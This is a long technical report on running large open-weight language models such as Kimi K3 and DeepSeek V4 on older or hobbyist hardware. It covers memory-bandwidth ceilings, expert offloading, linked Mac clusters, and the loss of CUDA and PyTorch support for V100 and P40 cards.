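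Model size has also grown unevenly. K3.1 Pro is no larger than K3, and Mistral's model is only as large as K2. But Business Standard reports in *Kimi K3's huge size keeps demand strong for AI memory and processors* that Alibaba has previewed Qwen 3.8-Max, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, so Moonshot is not alone in building at this scale.

By the final counts, K3 uses one in 27 of its parameters for each token, a larger share than K2 (one in 31) or V4 Pro (one in 33). K3 is less sparse than either, although that Bloomberg article, written a week before its weights came out, calls its sparsity a record. So K3 has to read more data and do more arithmetic per token, and it also needs more memory.

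One server with eight A100s has 640 GB of memory, which was enough to hold the largest open models until V4 Pro arrived, though K2-sized models already filled it. Kimi K2.6 takes up about 594 GB in INT4 and needs about 640 GB of GPU memory, according to *Serving Kimi K2.6 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, a guide from the Bulgarian supercomputing centre Discoverer.

Even a new server may not have enough memory for K3. Eight B200s have 1,440 GB in total, which is too little, and vLLM lists sixteen as the minimum. Eight B300s have more memory, but K3 barely fits. Buying the next generation of chips would have let someone with one server keep running the largest models only for a while.

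### What smaller models can now do

While the largest models grew, small ones reached scores that once required a large one. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported that R1 answered 71.5% of the science questions in GPQA Diamond correctly. The 2-bit Nemotron model that NVIDIA published in 2026 scores 86.4% and takes up 22 GB, a fifteenth of what R1 needs at 4 bits. The research group Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that the best open models that could run on a single top gaming card were 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. That estimate is more than a year old, and it is based on benchmark scores, which may overstate the abilities of small models that their developers tuned for such tests.

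DeepSeek V4.1-Flash matters more to a server owner because its main weights take about 276 GB at 4 bits, less than a fifth the size of K3's files. Moonshot tested the October version against K3.1 Pro, and IT之家 lists the results.

| Test | K3.1 Pro | V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 (programming) | 75.5 | 77.0 |
| APEX-Agents (professional work) | 69.4 | 69.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 94.2 | 92.2 |
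| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 51.1 | 42.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line tasks) | 65.7 | 42.3 |
| OfficeQA Pro v2 (financial documents) | 64.4 | 40.4 |

The smaller model matches the larger one on some demanding tasks and falls far behind on others, so no single number describes the gap. It also compares well with models between the two in size. Mistral Large 4 needs almost twice as much memory and scored 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in Mistral's own test, slightly below V4.1-Flash's score in Moonshot's test.

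On Kimi Code Bench 3.0 Long-horizon, Moonshot's internal test of long programming tasks, K3.1 Pro scored 61.2, K3 scored 55.95 and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 51.5. Moonshot designed and ran the test, so any bias would probably favour its own models. Even so, V4.1-Flash came within five points of K3, a much larger model that was then three months old.

Capability also rises when a developer keeps training a model of the same size. On Agent Arena, K3 improved on the average model by 0.9% and K3.1 Pro by 5.1%. Someone with enough old chips for K3 could get that gain without adding memory, once software for the new attention layers exists.

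### One server, a hundred chips, ten thousand

For the owner of one server with eight A100s, progress in smaller models matters far more than growth in the largest ones. The server cannot run K3.1 Pro at its published precision, while V4.1-Flash leaves more than half the server's memory free, although it needs a substitute for its FP4 indexer.

Extreme compression can fit K3 into the same server. Unsloth, a company that publishes compressed models, offers a "1-bit" version of Moonshot AI's K3 that takes 594 GB, an average of about 1.7 bits per parameter. Unsloth recommends at least 610 GB of memory, and the eight A100s have 640 GB. Unsloth reports a top-1 accuracy of about 78.9%, which seems to be how often the compressed model's most likely next token matches the original's. Disagreeing on about one token in five doesn't necessarily ruin an answer, but other models at this precision lost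 a good deal of accuracy on long tasks.

Unsloth ran this version at 36 tokens a second on four B200s and compared it with closed models on a single prompt, to draw a bursting aquarium. That is too little evidence to prefer it to V4.1-Flash, which DeepSeek trained for 4-bit use.

For an owner with about a hundred A100s, growth in the largest models matters more, because it determines how long they can run the best open model at all. Twelve servers hold three copies of K3 with plain tensor parallelism, or four if a pipeline works. If the largest models grew another 4.2-fold in the eighteen months after K3, the leading one in January 2028 would take about 6.5 TB, or at least 82 A100s, so one copy would still fit. This projection is based on only two models and doesn't account for speed, which would fall with so many servers in one chain.

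The same owner can trade quality for volume. If each copy of K3 on A100s matched the 147 tokens a second that local0state got from H200s, three copies would produce about 440 tokens a second. Twelve servers running V4-Flash at the speed yobo2u measured would produce nearly 15,000. The tests used different prompts and numbers of users, but those differences are too small to explain a gap of more than thirtyfold. A sensible owner would use the large model for the hardest steps and a small one for everything else.

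Ten thousand A100s could hold more than 300 copies of K3.1 Pro, or much larger models. At that scale, the constraint is each chip's throughput. SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3* compares throughput on an agentic programming workload when every user gets 50 tokens a second. A GB300 handles 8,047 tokens a second, a B200 3,976 and AMD's MI355X 1,622. The H200 is not in the ranking, and SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on H200* has no result for it even at 30 tokens a second per user. A100s would probably be slower than H200s, so a large fleet of them suits work that can wait.

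Smaller models also matter more to this owner, but for a different reason than for the owner of one server. Each task moved from K3.1 Pro to V4.1-Flash needs a fraction of the memory, which frees chips to run more copies. The largest models would have to grow several hundredfold before one no longer fit on the fleet.

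## Hobbyist machines built from old servers, used GPUs and Macs

Hobbyists rarely own a server full of A100s, so they look for cheaper ways to get hundreds of gigabytes of memory. Some use the ordinary memory of an old server, with or without a graphics card. Some buy Macs, whose graphics processors can use most of the machine's memory, and others combine several used graphics cards.

The ceiling formula, memory bandwidth divided by bytes read per token, helps explain why some of these machines are faster than others. Model size also matters, because several of the fastest home machines run small models. In this section, a frontier-scale model is one with at least 671 billion parameters, the size of R1.

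### Old servers without a GPU

A server's processor (CPU) can run a language model by itself, using ordinary memory. This is cheap but slow. A hobbyist called MattMo ran three recent models on a 14-year-old Dell PowerEdge R720, according to Hackaday. The server has two Xeon processors and 348 GB of DDR3 memory, and it generated at most about 4 tokens a second. MattMo estimates that one costs about $600 second-hand.

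None of the three models is frontier-scale. The largest, GLM 5.3 Flash, has 321 billion parameters, 18 billion of them active, according to Helix (2026). Classmethod (2026) gives 6 billion active parameters for what is probably the second model, Qwen 3.8 Flash. The third is a dense model with 27 billion parameters. Kimi K3's files take up 1,561 GB, which casts doubt on Hackaday's view that the server has enough memory for even the largest flagship models.

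Two processors of that age can together read about 100 GB a second from memory. With 4-bit weights, that would allow about 11 tokens a second with GLM 5.3 Flash, 6 or 7 with the dense model and more than 30 with Qwen 3.8 Flash. If the 4 tokens a second came from Qwen 3.8 Flash, the server reached about an eighth of the speed its memory would allow. Hackaday points to the small number of processor threads and the lack of newer instructions. The processors also have to unpack low-bit weights before multiplying them, so arithmetic probably limited the speed more than memory did.

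A newer server came much closer to its ceiling with a small model. point.free's *A 10 year old Xeon is all you need* describes a single 2016 Xeon with 128 GB of memory running Google's Gemma 4 26B, which uses 3.8 billion of its 25.2 billion parameters for each token. The builder later measured 11.9 tokens a second on a very short prompt while the machine was also doing other work.

The weights are about 25 GB, or roughly 8 bits per parameter, so generating each token requires reading about 4 GB. The builder describes the memory as DDR3, though that processor normally takes DDR4. Depending on the memory type, the server can read 50 to 70 GB per second, enough for about 13 to 17 tokens per second.

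The builder also used speculative decoding, which can raise that ceiling. It helps an MoE model less than a dense one because the drafted tokens use different experts. Based on point.free's expert counts, checking four tokens at once requires reading about twice as many weights as generating one.

New processors can also be slow. ServeTheHome's *Running the Deepseek-R1 671B Model at FP16 Fidelity Alongside Virtualized Workloads* reports about 1.4 tokens a second from two current AMD EPYC 9965 processors with default settings. At 16 bits, R1 has to read 74 GB from memory for each token, and the two processors together can read over 1,100 GB a second. In theory they could generate about 15 tokens a second, so most of the shortfall must come from the software and settings.

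### One GPU, with the experts in ordinary memory

Expert offloading divides an MoE model between a GPU and a CPU. The GPU holds the attention layers, the shared experts and the KV cache, which every token needs. The other experts stay in system memory. In each layer, the GPU computes attention and sends the token's activations to the CPU, which multiplies them by the chosen experts' weights and sends back the result.

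*KTransformers* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that runs models this way. For DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter models, it puts 17 billion parameters on the GPU and 654 billion in ordinary memory. Each token uses 8 of the 256 experts in a layer, so the CPU reads about 20 billion parameters per token, or about 11.6 GB in the usual 4-bit format. Copying those weights to the GPU for every token would be much slower, because the link to the GPU carries at most 32 GB a second, which would allow fewer than 3 tokens a second.

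With 4-bit weights, the model needs 382 GB of ordinary memory and 14 GB on the graphics card, according to KTransformers' *GPT-4/o1-level Local VSCode Copilot on a Desktop with only 24GB VRAM* (2025). The developers measured 12.2 tokens a second on two Xeon Gold processors from 2023 and one RTX 4090D, a gaming card. The widely used program llama.cpp ran at 4.5 tokens a second on the same processors.

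Those processors can in theory read 614 GB a second, enough to generate about 53 tokens a second, so KTransformers reached less than a quarter of the theoretical speed. With one processor it generated 8.7 tokens a second, and adding the other raised that by only 40%. Each processor has its own memory and reads the other's more slowly. On a similar server, Chen and colleagues measured 220 GB a second when a processor used its own memory and 125 GB a second when it used the other's.

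The CPU and GPU also spend time waiting for each other. In the researchers' 16-bit test, DeepSeek V3 ran at 5.87 tokens a second, although the processors' measured bandwidth would have allowed almost 11. The CPU was busy only 74% of the time because it waited while the GPU computed attention. The researchers then let some experts finish during the next layer's attention and added their results one layer late. This kept the CPU busy all the time and raised the speed by a third, to about 7.8 tokens a second. In the 4-bit version, delaying six of the eight experts lowered the average score on LiveBench, a mixed set of tests, by 0.5%, compared with 13.3% when those six were left out.

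Older workstations can do about as well if they store the experts in fewer bits, though this loses some accuracy. In the GitHub discussion *Deepseek-R1*, a user reports about 11.7 tokens a second from a roughly 2-bit version of R1 on a Threadripper Pro 3995WX with 256 GB of DDR4 and an RTX 3090. That processor can read about 188 GB a second from memory, which allows nearly 30 tokens a second.

*Key Highlights From Running DeepSeek R-1 671B on 14x RTX 3090s* (Osman, 2025) describes running 4-bit R1 with KTransformers on an EPYC 7713 server with 512 GB of memory. The processor can read about 205 GB a second, which limits it to 18 tokens a second. If such a server reached a third of that limit, as the single Xeon Gold did, it would generate about 6 tokens a second. The server can be fairly cheap. The builder in *DeepSeek R1 on Edge Hardware Benchmark vs Reality* paid $1,900 for a used Dell R640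 before adding an RTX 4090.

Adding even one GPU speeds up prompt processing considerably. *GLM-4.7-Flash IQ5_K Benchmark* tests a small 30-billion-parameter model on a modern EPYC server. The CPU alone processed 100 prompt tokens a second and generated 20. With the experts in system memory and the rest of the model on a GPU, the server processed 1,635 and generated 67. With the whole model on the GPU, it processed 3,723 and generated 99.

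Software can also keep the most frequently used experts in the card's memory. Hackaday reports that a program called Strata does this with a 125-billion-parameter Qwen model on a 12 GB RTX 5070. Strata's developer claims 50 to 90 tokens a second with speculative decoding.

noze's *KTransformers* lists Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.2 among the newer models that KTransformers supported by June 2026. Kimi K3 suits this method less well because the parameters it uses for every token would take up more than 27 GB even at 4 bits, too much for a 24 GB gaming card.

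### Macs with unified memory

Most computers have separate memory for the CPU and the GPU, but in a Mac with unified memory the two share it, so the GPU can hold a model that would otherwise need several graphics cards. The M3 Ultra Mac Studio of 2025 came with up to 512 GB and read it at about 800 GB a second. Its successor, the M5 Ultra, has the same maximum and reads it at 1.2 TB a second, according to Apple's *Mac Studio*.

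One 512 GB Mac can therefore hold R1 at 4 bits. Generating each token requires reading about 21 GB from memory, which limits the M3 Ultra to 38 tokens a second and the M5 Ultra to 57. If the M3 Ultra reaches a third to a half of its limit, it would generate about 13 to 19 tokens a second.

Larger models need several linked Macs. Geerling (2025), in *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio*, tested four M3 Ultra machines that Apple had lent him. Together they had 1.5 TB of memory and cost just under $40,000. They ran Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model, at about 30 tokens a second.

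Generating each token with K2 at 4 bits requires reading about 16 GB of weights. Four Macs reading at once could do this about 200 times a second, but Geerling's cluster took 33 milliseconds per token, or about 30 tokens a second. Communication between the Macs accounts for part of the difference. Geerling used RDMA, which lets one machine access another's memory directly and cuts the delay of each exchange from 300 microseconds to less than 50. With two exchanges in each of K2's 61 layers, communication would take 37 milliseconds per token at 300 microseconds per exchange, which is longer than the measured total, and about 6 milliseconds at 50. Reading the weights takes at least another 5 milliseconds. Much of the remaining time probably goes to starting many small tasks, as on other machines with one user.

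Geerling also had stability problems with the early software he was testing, and some failures forced him to restart the whole cluster. He had seen RDMA work with at most four Macs, because each Mac needs its own cable to every other Mac.

Meta released Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-parameter model, in October 2026 and worked with Apple to make it run on M5 Ultra machines. Engadget's *Meta built a huge open-weight AI model for Macs* (2026) quotes Meta's claim that two 512 GB Mac Studios can hold the entire model. The weights take up 816 GB at 8 bits, which leaves about 200 GB free across the two machines, and at 4 bits they would fit on one.

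TechRadar's *Apple charges over 100% more to double Mac Studio M5 Ultra memory* points out that each machine in the pair keeps its own memory and that the cable between them carries about 15 GB a second, roughly an eightieth of the M5 Ultra's memory bandwidth. The software has to divide the model so that each machine works from its own half. Meta also describes the pair as behaving like one computer with a terabyte of unified memory, which overstates how closely they are joined.

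The only published speed is over 36 tokens a second on four machines, a figure that Letem světem Applem's *Meta představila Muse Spark Open* (2026) attributes to Apple. Apple also says four linked Macs run AI models up to three times as fast as one, according to Digital Trends' *Apple’s M5 Ultra Mac Studio gets a huge AI boost* (2026). Two machines might therefore generate about 20 tokens a second, but nobody outside the two companies seems to have measured it.

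NVIDIA's GB10 boxes also have unified memory, with 128 GB each and 273 GB a second of bandwidth. *GLM-5.2 IQ4_XS on 4× GB10* reports 6.28 tokens a second from four linked boxes running the 744-billion-parameter GLM-5.2 at about 4 bits. Because llama.cpp divides the layers among the boxes and they take turns, the maximum speed is that of a single box, about 14 tokens a second.

### Used cards on mining-rig slots

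Cryptocurrency miners connected many graphics cards to one computer through PCIe x1 slots, which have one data lane instead of the usual sixteen. Tom's Hardware's *Caveman repurposes old mining rig for local AI* reports that such a slot barely slows a language model. The builder combined a CMP 170HX, a former mining card with 64 GB of memory, with an 8 GB Quadro RTX 4000 on an x1 slot. The two cards ran OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B at 91 tokens a second, down from 121 before the slower Quadro was added. The slot was busy only 10% of the time.

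When each card holds some of the layers, only one token's activations cross the slot at a time during generation. Even for a model as wide as R1, that is 7,168 numbers, or about 14 kilobytes at 16 bits. Tensor parallelism kept the slot 45% busy. It raised generation to 101 tokens a second but cut prompt reading from 1,113 tokens a second to 671, because thousands of a prompt's tokens cross the slot at once.

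GPT-OSS-120B has about 5 billion active parameters, or roughly 3 GB. The memory bandwidth of these two cards would allow nearly 400 tokens a second, more than four times the measured speed. When part of the model had to be held in system memory, the machine still generated 52 tokens a second.

This rig ran a model less than a fifth the size of R1. AI-Radar reports that six RTX 3090s, with 144 GB of GPU memory in total, ran a larger model, GLM-5.2 at 2 bits, at 7.8 tokens a second. At 2 bits, its 744 billion parameters take up at least 186 GB, so part of the model must have been in ordinary memory, which AI-Radar doesn't mention. That would also explain the low speed.

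### Measured speeds against the ceiling

The first table lists the hardware, and the second lists the models. Bandwidths and ceilings are theoretical. A dash means the builder gave no figure.

| Machine | Memory for the model | Memory bandwidth | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dell R720 | 348 GB | about 100 GB/s | about $600 |
| 2016 Xeon | 128 GB | 50 to 70 GB/s | – (recycled) |
| Two Xeon Golds, RTX 4090D | 1 TB, plus 24 GB on the card | 614 GB/s | – |
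| Threadripper Pro, RTX 3090 | 256 GB, plus 24 GB on the card | 188 GB/s | – |
| Four M3 Ultra Macs | 1.5 TB | about 3,200 GB/s in total | just under $40,000 |
| Mining rig | 72 GB | about 1,500 and 416 GB/s | – |

| Machine | Model | Bits per weight | Ceiling (tokens/s) | Decode (tokens/s) | Prompt reading (tokens/s) | Frontier-scale? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dell R720 | Three, up to 321 billion | 4 (assumed) | 6 to 34 | 4 at most | – | No |
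| 2016 Xeon | Gemma 4 26B | 8 | 13 to 17 | 11.9 | 20 (7-token test) | No |
| Two Xeon Golds, RTX 4090D | DeepSeek V3 | 4 | 53 | 12.2 | 83 | Yes |
| Threadripper Pro, RTX 3090 | R1 | about 2 | 29 | 11.7 | – | Yes |
| Four M3 Ultra Macs | Kimi K2 Thinking | 4 | 200 | 30 | – | Yes |
| Mining rig | GPT-OSS-120B | 4 | about 400 | 91 | 671 to 1,113 | No |

The highest decode speed in the table is from a small model. None of these machines ran K3, the largest open model. The four Macs have 1,536 GB of memory in total, slightly less than the size of K3's files.

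### Why prompt reading matters more for agents

Prompt reading depends on arithmetic, in which CPUs and Macs are much weaker than data-centre GPUs. Chat users hardly notice the slower reading. The Xeon Gold machine reads about 80 tokens a second and generates 12, so it takes under 3 seconds to read a 200-token question and 25 seconds to write a 300-token answer.

An agent reads far more than it writes, because every file it opens and every tool result becomes part of its prompt. If an agent took 30 steps, reading 3,000 new tokens and writing 300 in each, the same machine would spend 19 minutes reading and 12 minutes writing. With llama.cpp, which reads only 10 tokens a second on that machine, the task would take about three hours, four-fifths of it spent reading. These estimates are optimistic, since the developers tested prompts of at most 8,000 tokens and the agent's prompt would reach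 almost 100,000 by the end of the task.

They also assume the server keeps the KV cache between steps. If it had to reread the whole history at each step, reading alone would take over five hours at 80 tokens a second.

Newer hardware can reduce the wait. Recent Intel processors have AMX, a set of circuits for multiplying matrices, which KTransformers used to raise prompt reading to 255 tokens a second. Used EPYC servers don't have AMX. Apple's M5 Ultra has new matrix circuits in its GPU, and the company claims up to 4.3 times the AI computing power of the M3 Ultra.

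Willison describes another remedy in *NVIDIA DGX Spark + Apple Mac Studio = 4x Faster LLM Inference*. EXO Labs paired an M3 Ultra Mac with NVIDIA's DGX Spark, a small computer built around the GB10, and made a small model 2.8 times as fast on a prompt of 8,192 tokens. The two machines complement each other. Tom's Hardware found that an M4 Max Mac generates text faster than a GB10 but reads prompts more slowly, especially long ones.

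Poor software can cause long waits even on a fast card. In Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond*, llama.cpp took roughly 30 minutes to produce the first token at long contexts on an RTX 5090. The older RTX 3090 didn't have this problem, so the testers suspected a bug.

### What a slow machine can do in a day

A slow machine can still produce a lot of text if it runs day and night. The table shows the output from nonstop generation.

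| Tokens a second | Tokens a day | Time for a 32,768-token reasoning trace | Traces a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 345,600 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 10 |
| 12 | 1,036,800 | 46 minutes | 31 |
| 25 | 2,160,000 | 22 minutes | 65 |

At 4 tokens a second, text appears a little more slowly than most people read. A machine this slow suits short questions and overnight jobs, such as summarizing or sorting a few hundred documents. It can also do long reasoning, but each answer would take hours.

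At 12 tokens a second, chat is comfortable and a person can get through a few dozen hard questions a day. The Xeon Gold machine could run the 30-step agent task about 46 times a day, or 8 times with llama.cpp. That is enough for someone who gives an agent a job and returns later, but too slow for a programmer who wants to correct the agent as it works.

At 25 tokens a second, a coding assistant becomes practical for one person if the machine also processes prompts quickly enough. None of these speeds is enough to generate text for thousands of people or run dozens of agents at once.

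Old hardware also uses a lot of electricity for each token. If the R720 draws 300 watts and power costs 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for a million tokens at 4 a second costs about $4.20. Geerling's four Macs each draw less than 250 watts, so at 30 tokens a second the electricity for a million tokens from a much larger model costs at most $1.85.

### How the memory shortage changed the cost

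A memory shortage in 2026 made new machines of this kind much more expensive. A 512 GB M3 Ultra Mac cost $9,499 in March 2025, according to TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM* (2026). Apple stopped selling that version a year later, and by May 2026 it had withdrawn the 256 GB version too. The 512 GB M5 Ultra now starts at $22,299. Upgrading from 96 GB to 512 GB used to cost $9.62 per additional gigabyte and now costs $37.26.

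Two 512 GB Macs for Muse Spark Open therefore cost $44,598. Four 256 GB Macs can also hold the model and have twice the total bandwidth. They cost $43,196 at TechRadar's price of $10,799 each. Engadget had estimated roughly $38,000 for four before Apple announced the price of the largest version. Replacing Geerling's cluster with M5 Ultra machines of the same memory would cost about $66,000, even with much less storage.

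Buyers of old servers can avoid part of this increase because the servers use DDR3 memory, which current computers can't use. At Apple's upgrade price, the R720's 348 GB would cost almost $13,000, more than twenty times MattMo's estimate for the whole server. But these servers have old processors and low memory bandwidth, and 348 GB is slightly too little for KTransformers' 4-bit version of R1.

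## The V100 and the end of software support

A used V100 would speed up most of the home-built machines above. The card dates from 2017 and reads its memory at 900 GB a second, about nine times as fast as the old Dell server does. But in 2025 and 2026, NVIDIA and the developers of the main open-source AI programs dropped support for it in their new releases. Chips can become hard to use this way long before they break. How much this hinders an owner depends on whether someone is willing to adapt the software.

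### The layers between a model and a chip

Several layers of software turn a model's weights into work for a chip. From the bottom up, they are:

- The driver controls the chip and loads programs onto it.
- The CUDA toolkit contains NVIDIA's compiler and its libraries for common calculations, such as cuBLAS for multiplying matrices.
- Kernels are the small programs that run on the chip itself. One might compute attention, and another might expand 4-bit weights and multiply them.
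- PyTorch is the framework in which most developers write their models. It picks a kernel for each operation.
- A serving engine, such as vLLM or SGLang, accepts requests, groups them into batches and manages the KV cache.

NVIDIA gives each chip design a number called its compute capability. It is 6.1 for the P40, 7.0 for the V100, 7.5 for the Turing chips of 2018, 8.0 for the A100 and 9.0 for the H100. A compiled kernel runs only on the designs its developer compiled it for.

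Developers can also ship PTX, an intermediate code that the driver translates for the user's chip. *Raising the baseline for the `nvptx64-nvidia-cuda` target* (Kjeka, 2026) explains that one setting determines which chips can run the PTX and another determines which drivers can load it. It announces higher minimums for both in version 1.97 of the Rust programming language, due in July 2026. PTX lets old programs run on new chips, but code built for a newer chip design won't run on an older one.

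Each layer relies on the ones below it, so when one drops a chip, the layers above usually follow.

### What ended for Pascal and Volta

The compiler and libraries in NVIDIA's *CUDA Toolkit 13.0*, released in 2025, no longer support Pascal (the P40's generation) or Volta (the V100's). Programs built with version 12.9 or earlier still run, according to NVIDIA's *Navigating GPU Architecture Support*. The last driver branch for these chips is 580, which NVIDIA plans to maintain until mid-2028. In 2026 NVIDIA was still updating it and still listed the V100 and P40.

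PyTorch's developers publish ready-made builds for several CUDA versions. In version 2.8 they dropped Pascal from the CUDA 12.8 build, partly to keep the files small, according to PyTorch's *CUDA toolkit version and architecture support update*. In version 2.11 they also dropped Volta from that build so that they could update cuDNN, a neural-network library that NVIDIA distributes separately from the CUDA toolkit. Newer versions of cuDNN no longer supported Volta chips such as the V100, according to PyTorch's *Dropping Volta support from CUDA-12.8 binaries for release 2.11*.

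That left one build, for CUDA 12.6, which the project kept for old chips. PyTorch's *Notice* (2026) announces the end of that build too. Version 2.14 is the last with a ready-made build for Pascal or Volta, and from 2.15 owners of those chips have to compile PyTorch themselves. The developers still compile one CUDA 12.6 version to catch breakages. They also asked V100 users to object if the change would disrupt their work, because Volta, the V100's generation, is the most widely used of those affected.

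vLLM dropped the V100 a little earlier. According to vLLM's *GPU*, its installation guide, version 0.18.1 still ran on compute capability 7.0. The current edition of the guide, vLLM's *GPU*, requires 7.5. In *Support for V100 (sm 70) on vllm 0.20*, a forum question, a V100 owner describes trying to install version 0.20 with CUDA 12.6, which PyTorch still supported, and failing. The forum's automated assistant recommended staying on 0.18 or older.

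SGLang is also moving away from the V100, at least in the versions NVIDIA packages. NVIDIA's *SGLang Release Notes* describe a 2026 package for the A100 and H100 that uses CUDA 13.2, which cannot compile code for Volta, the V100's architecture.

| Layer | P40 (Pascal) | V100 (Volta) | Turing and Ampere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Branch 580, until mid-2028 | Branch 580, until mid-2028 | Current |
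| CUDA toolkit | 12.9 | 12.9 | Current |
| PyTorch, ready-made | 2.14 | 2.14 | Current |
| vLLM | Below the minimum by 0.18.1 | 0.18 | Current |

NVIDIA has not announced an end date for Turing or Ampere. The release notes for NVIDIA's *CUDA Toolkit 13.2* list only Maxwell, Pascal and Volta as deprecated, and *CUDA Toolkit 13.4 Adds Windows on Arm Support* mentions no further removals. The V100 lost toolkit support about eight years after its announcement and will lose driver updates after about eleven. If NVIDIA treated the A100 the same way, it would lose toolkit support in 2028 and driver updates in 2031.

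A chip can lose support for running language models before it loses general support. NVIDIA's *support matrix* for Dynamo, its software for serving models across many machines, includes only Ampere and later GPUs, so Turing is already missing.

AMD owners have had less time with software support than Nvidia owners. vLLM supports AMD's data-centre cards from the MI200 series onward, which leaves out the MI50, MI60 and MI100. AMD launched the MI100 in 2020, the same year Nvidia launched the A100.

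### Why new models fail on chips that still have support

Developers usually write a new model's kernels first for the chips that most large customers are buying, as they did with V4's sparse attention. NVIDIA's first Dynamo release for DeepSeek V4 ran only on Blackwell, although Dynamo itself supports Ampere. PyTorch 2.11 added FlashAttention-4, a fast attention method, only for Hopper and Blackwell, according to PyTorch.

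The launch of V4 Pro on AMD's MI355X shows how much speed depends on kernels. The MI355X is a recent chip with FP4 circuits, but Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) found in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* that on launch day it produced only 1 or 2 tokens a second for each user. The published FP4 weights did not work, so they had to use an FP8 version. By day 26, AMD's engineers had raised throughput more than a hundredfold, almost entirely by replacing PyTorch's general-purpose code with kernels written for the chip.

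A V100 owner who got V4 running on general-purpose code could expect a similar slowdown, without a team from the manufacturer to fix it.

### Three attempts to run V4-Flash

In 2026 a hobbyist tried to run V4-Flash on four P40s using DeepSeek's own code. PyTorch 2.11 detected all four cards, but even an ordinary 32-bit multiplication failed because the build contained no kernels for Pascal. The hobbyist then loaded the model on a Strix Halo machine, a small AMD computer with 128 GB of unified memory.

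The hobbyist concluded that the P40's missing FP8 support was decisive, but the two machines ran different software. The Strix Halo used a modified version of llama.cpp and a 58 GB copy of the model at about 1.6 bits per weight, a format that does not need FP8 circuits. The P40s have 96 GB of memory in total, enough for that copy, but the hobbyist does not seem to have tried it on them. The Strix Halo ran the model poorly, generating an estimated 1 or 2 tokens a second and answering "What is 2+2?" with a row of repeated symbols.

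In *Seeking Help*, a vLLM user could not run V4-Flash on eight RTX 4090s with 48 GB each. These cards date from 2022, have FP8 circuits and together hold 384 GB, more than twice what the model needs, but standard vLLM had no V4 kernels for them. The forum's assistant suggested an unofficial branch that some 4090 owners had reportedly used successfully. Its advice is weak evidence because it confused the 4090's design number with a newer chip's.

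The owner in *Is there a way to perform DeepSeek-V4-Flash inference using vLLM* had eight H800s, a Chinese-market version of the H100, but wasn't allowed to update their driver. The machine ran Qwen3 on vLLM 0.17.1, but V4-Flash needed a newer version of vLLM. The assistant suggested an NVIDIA compatibility package that lets newer CUDA programs run on an older data-centre driver, but warned that it might not work with V4-Flash. An administrator could have fixed the problem with an ordinary driver update.

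### Working around missing support

The simplest workaround is to stop updating. A V100 owner can keep driver 580, CUDA 12.9 or older, PyTorch 2.14 and vLLM 0.18, preferably as a saved disk image or container. Nothing in this software expires, so a model that runs on it today should still run in ten years. After mid-2028 the driver will get no more security fixes, which matters less on a machine without an internet connection. But the frozen versions do not include code for later models.

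llama.cpp avoids several of the layers. It has its own kernels, does not use PyTorch, and can be compiled by the owner with an old CUDA toolkit. Someone still has to add each new model design. For V4-Flash on the Strix Halo, this meant correcting more than twenty mismatched names between the program and the model's files, then changing one kernel to accept low-bit numbers. The hobbyist described the work as an afternoon of debugging.

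Developers can also write kernels in Triton, the portable language used for some of vLLM's Kimi K3 code. The open-source project FlagOS used it to adapt V4 to eight chip families on launch day: NVIDIA's H100 and H20, and Chinese accelerators from Huawei, Hygon, MetaX, Moore Threads, Kunlunxin, T-Head and Iluvatar. The team rewrote V4's main operations in Triton, expanded the FP4 weights to BF16 for chips that needed it, and split the model differently so that it could run on cards with only 32 or 64 GB of memory.

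Portable code can be fast. FlagOS measured 70.7 tokens a second for V4-Flash with portable code on an H20, 12% more than with DeepSeek's own kernels. However, that comparison covers only one of the eight chip families, and the H20 is a recent chip.

The FlagOS method would only partly help a V100 owner. V4-Flash takes up 568 GB in BF16, enough to fill eighteen 32 GB V100s before counting any cache. The V100 also has no BF16 circuits. Its 16-bit format, FP16, cannot represent numbers above 65,504, while BF16 goes up to about 3 × 10³⁸. Someone would therefore have to check that the model's activations stay within FP16's smaller range.

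A weight-only version would be more practical. AppMana's V4-Flash conversion for A100-generation cards takes 169 GB and would fit on eight 32 GB V100s, but its kernels would need rewriting for Volta, and nobody seems to have published such a port.

### What people ran on V100s in 2026

The most complete V100 software is 1CatAI's *1Cat-vLLM*, a version of vLLM modified only for this card. It has its own kernels for attention and for multiplying 4-bit weights, and it uses CUDA 12.8. The developers publish prebuilt packages, so users don't have to compile anything. The table lists their recommended settings, all with a context of 262,144 tokens. The speed ceilings are the cards' combined memory bandwidth divided by the size of the weights the model reads per token at 4 bits, without speculative decoding.

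| Model | V100s (32 GB) | Requests at once | Ceiling for one user (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2 | 1 | 130 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 4 | 4 | 270 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (MoE) | 4 | 1 | 2,400 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (MoE) | 4 | 1 | 720 |

1CatAI's documentation gives no measured speeds. The A800 server, the linked Macs and the mining rig described earlier ran MoE models at about 6% to 25% of their ceilings. At those efficiencies, the 122-billion-parameter model would generate roughly 40 to 180 tokens a second on four V100s.

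That would be comfortable for one person. The first request can take 1 to 3 minutes longer because the software compiles kernels and warms up.

Hackaday's *Wrangling Datacenter GPUs Into A Desktop* describes a smaller build. A hobbyist named Andrew made a board that connects two V100s to a desktop computer and ran Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 35B on them. Gemma was somewhat faster because it fitted entirely in the cards' memory. Hackaday calls the results competitive with online models but gives no speeds or scores to support this.

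None of these models is frontier-scale. R1 at 4 bits would need at least eleven 32 GB V100s, and in practice probably sixteen across two servers. The V100's main use in 2026 is therefore running small and medium-sized models that someone has already adapted for it.

### What it costs to adapt a new model

Loss of support mainly stops people who depend on ready-made packages and organizations whose rules require current software with security updates. It also stops people who, like the H800 owner, cannot change the machine they use. It delays people who can write GPU kernels, but once they publish their work, it barely affects others with the same chip.

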